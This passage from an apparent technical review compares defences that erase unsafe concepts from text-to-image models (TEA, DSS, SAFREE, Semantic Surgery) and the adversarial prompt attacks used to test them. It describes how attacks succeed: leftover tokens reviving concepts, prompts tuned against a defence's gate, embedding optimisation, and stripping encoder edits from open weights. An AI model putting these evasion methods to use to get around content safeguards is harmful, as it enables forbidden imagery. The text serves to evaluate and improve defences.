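The measured results are still strong. Across three sets of adversarial prompts, the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 92.6% to 1.1%, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the attack success rate fell from 42.8% to 7.5%, while SAFREE lowered it only to 25.1%.

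In one of the paper's ablations, Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that named the concept, instead of every word in the prompt, and the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The other tokens evidently carried enough information about the concept to bring it back. This is a problem for SAFREE, which edits the embeddings of selected tokens and leaves the rest unchanged.

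TEA's protection is in the text encoder. Farashah and colleagues moved encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1 without further training, because the two generators share encoder types. The defence is therefore easy to install, but anyone who has the weights can remove it just as easily. The paper excludes such attackers from its threat model.

### Correcting during generation

*DSS* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves all weights unchanged and acts during image generation. It assumes that users may know how the defence works and may optimise text or embeddings, but cannot change the pipeline. This corresponds to the first two levels of access.

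A gate compares the generator's cross-attention features with those for unsafe and harmless prompts. If the features look unsafe, DSS corrects both the text conditioning and the cross-attention features, so it is only partly an embedding edit. The correction moves a vector $f$ along the line from an unsafe reference $s$ to a harmless one $b$:

$$f'=f+a\,(b-s)$$

The reference $b$ is a weighted average of nearby harmless examples, with more weight on those most similar to the current vector. The method chooses $a$ to bring $f'$ close to $b$ without moving it too far from $f$, and a number $\lambda$ sets the balance. For $f=s$, the result is $(\lambda s+b)/(1+\lambda)$. With $s=(5,0)$, $b=(0,5)$ and $\lambda=0.25$, the vector moves to $(1,4)$.

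On ordinary prompts, correcting only the text conditioning left nudity in 9.4% of pictures, cats in 8.0% and Van Gogh's style in 12.0%. With both corrections, the rates were 0%, 2.0% and 0%.

Choosing the harmless reference separately for each prompt matters most against attackers who know how the defence works. When Gong and colleagues used one fixed, generic reference, prompts designed to withstand the correction succeeded 83.2% of the time on average, compared with 29.0% against the full method. In another test, replacing all the harmless examples with unrelated ones raised the failure rate only from 0 to 5.6%. Tests without such attackers can therefore make badly chosen references look almost as good as well-chosen ones.

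### Why SAFREE's robustness figures disagree

Yoon and colleagues report an attack success rate of 11.4% for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell prompts. Xiong and colleagues measured 55.8% for SAFREE and 1.05% for their own method, Semantic Surgery. Two other groups tested SAFREE on prompts from this family, and all four groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Measured by | Target | No safeguard | SAFREE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
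| Yoon and colleagues | nudity | 83.1% | 11.4% |
| Park and colleagues | nudity | 79.7% | 27.8% |
| Farashah and colleagues | nudity | 98.1% | 76.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues | objects | – | 55.8% |

The 11.4% and 55.8% results are compatible because Xiong's group used 380 prompts aimed at erased objects, while Yoon's group used prompts for nudity. But results for nudity alone range from 11.4% to 76.6%, so the difference in target explains only part of the disagreement.

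The prompt sets probably differ as well. If each prompt produced one picture, the rates that Yoon's and Park's groups measured match 9 and 22 successes out of 79 prompts, while the 76.6% matches 82 out of 107. Even the rates within Yoon and colleagues' comparison may come from different sets, since no whole number of successes out of 79 gives their 33.1% for UCE.

The definition of success can matter just as much. On one set of adversarial prompts, the detector NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures from an unprotected FLUX.1, but LlavaGuard, a vision-language model used to assess safety, flagged only 11.5% of the same pictures. Farashah and colleagues found clothed people in some of the pictures that NudeNet flagged after TEA's edit. A more sensitive detector alone cannot explain the high rate they report for SAFREE, because it would also have raised their rate for UCE, which was 21.5%, below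 the 33.1% that Yoon's group reports. The choice of prompts or the way each group ran SAFREE must also have contributed.

SAFREE's robustness on Ring-A-Bell is therefore quite uncertain. The 11.4% attack success rate was also its best result on the four adversarial sets that Yoon and colleagues used. On the other three, 28.2% to 58.5% of attacks succeeded.

Semantic Surgery's 1.05% corresponds to 4 successful attacks out of 380, compared with 15 for MACE, the next best method. But the same text-only version failed about four to six times as often on ordinary requests for erased objects. Ring-A-Bell prompts can read strangely, but their embeddings point strongly towards the concept, which is what the presence score measures. A good result on them is therefore weak evidence of how the method handles prompts that only hint at the object.

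Xiong and colleagues also adapted an existing attack that manipulates embeddings directly, the closest of these tests to premise 5, but it never succeeded. They consider the attacker's goals contradictory because the embedding must produce the concept but score as free of it. That is true only if the generator has no other way to produce the concept, and the results for learned embeddings suggest that it often has one. A failed search is also weak evidence that no such embedding exists, especially since the presence score is almost flat away from its threshold and gives a gradient-based search little guidance.

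Gong and colleagues' experiments show that an attack's success depends heavily on whether it suits the defence. The table gives success rates for attacks that try to generate sexual content with Stable Diffusion 1.4, against DSS and against PromptGuard, Yuan and colleagues' learned safety tokens.

| Prompts | PromptGuard | DSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompts for every defence | 17.5–55.3% | 2.5–3.5% |
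| Generated separately against each defence | 63.3–76.0% | 13.0–19.5% |
| Designed with knowledge of how DSS works | – | 17.5–25.5% |

Prompts designed to get past DSS succeeded 13.5% to 43.5% of the time across sexual content, weapons and Van Gogh's style. When the prompts targeted only the gate, 10% of those for sexual content passed it undetected and produced the forbidden picture. Semantic Surgery depends on a similar gate, so its 0% rate may well rise under an attack designed around its presence score. Gong and colleagues' threat model also allows users to optimise embeddings, but their tests used text prompts, so attacks on DSS may succeed more often when a service accepts vectors.
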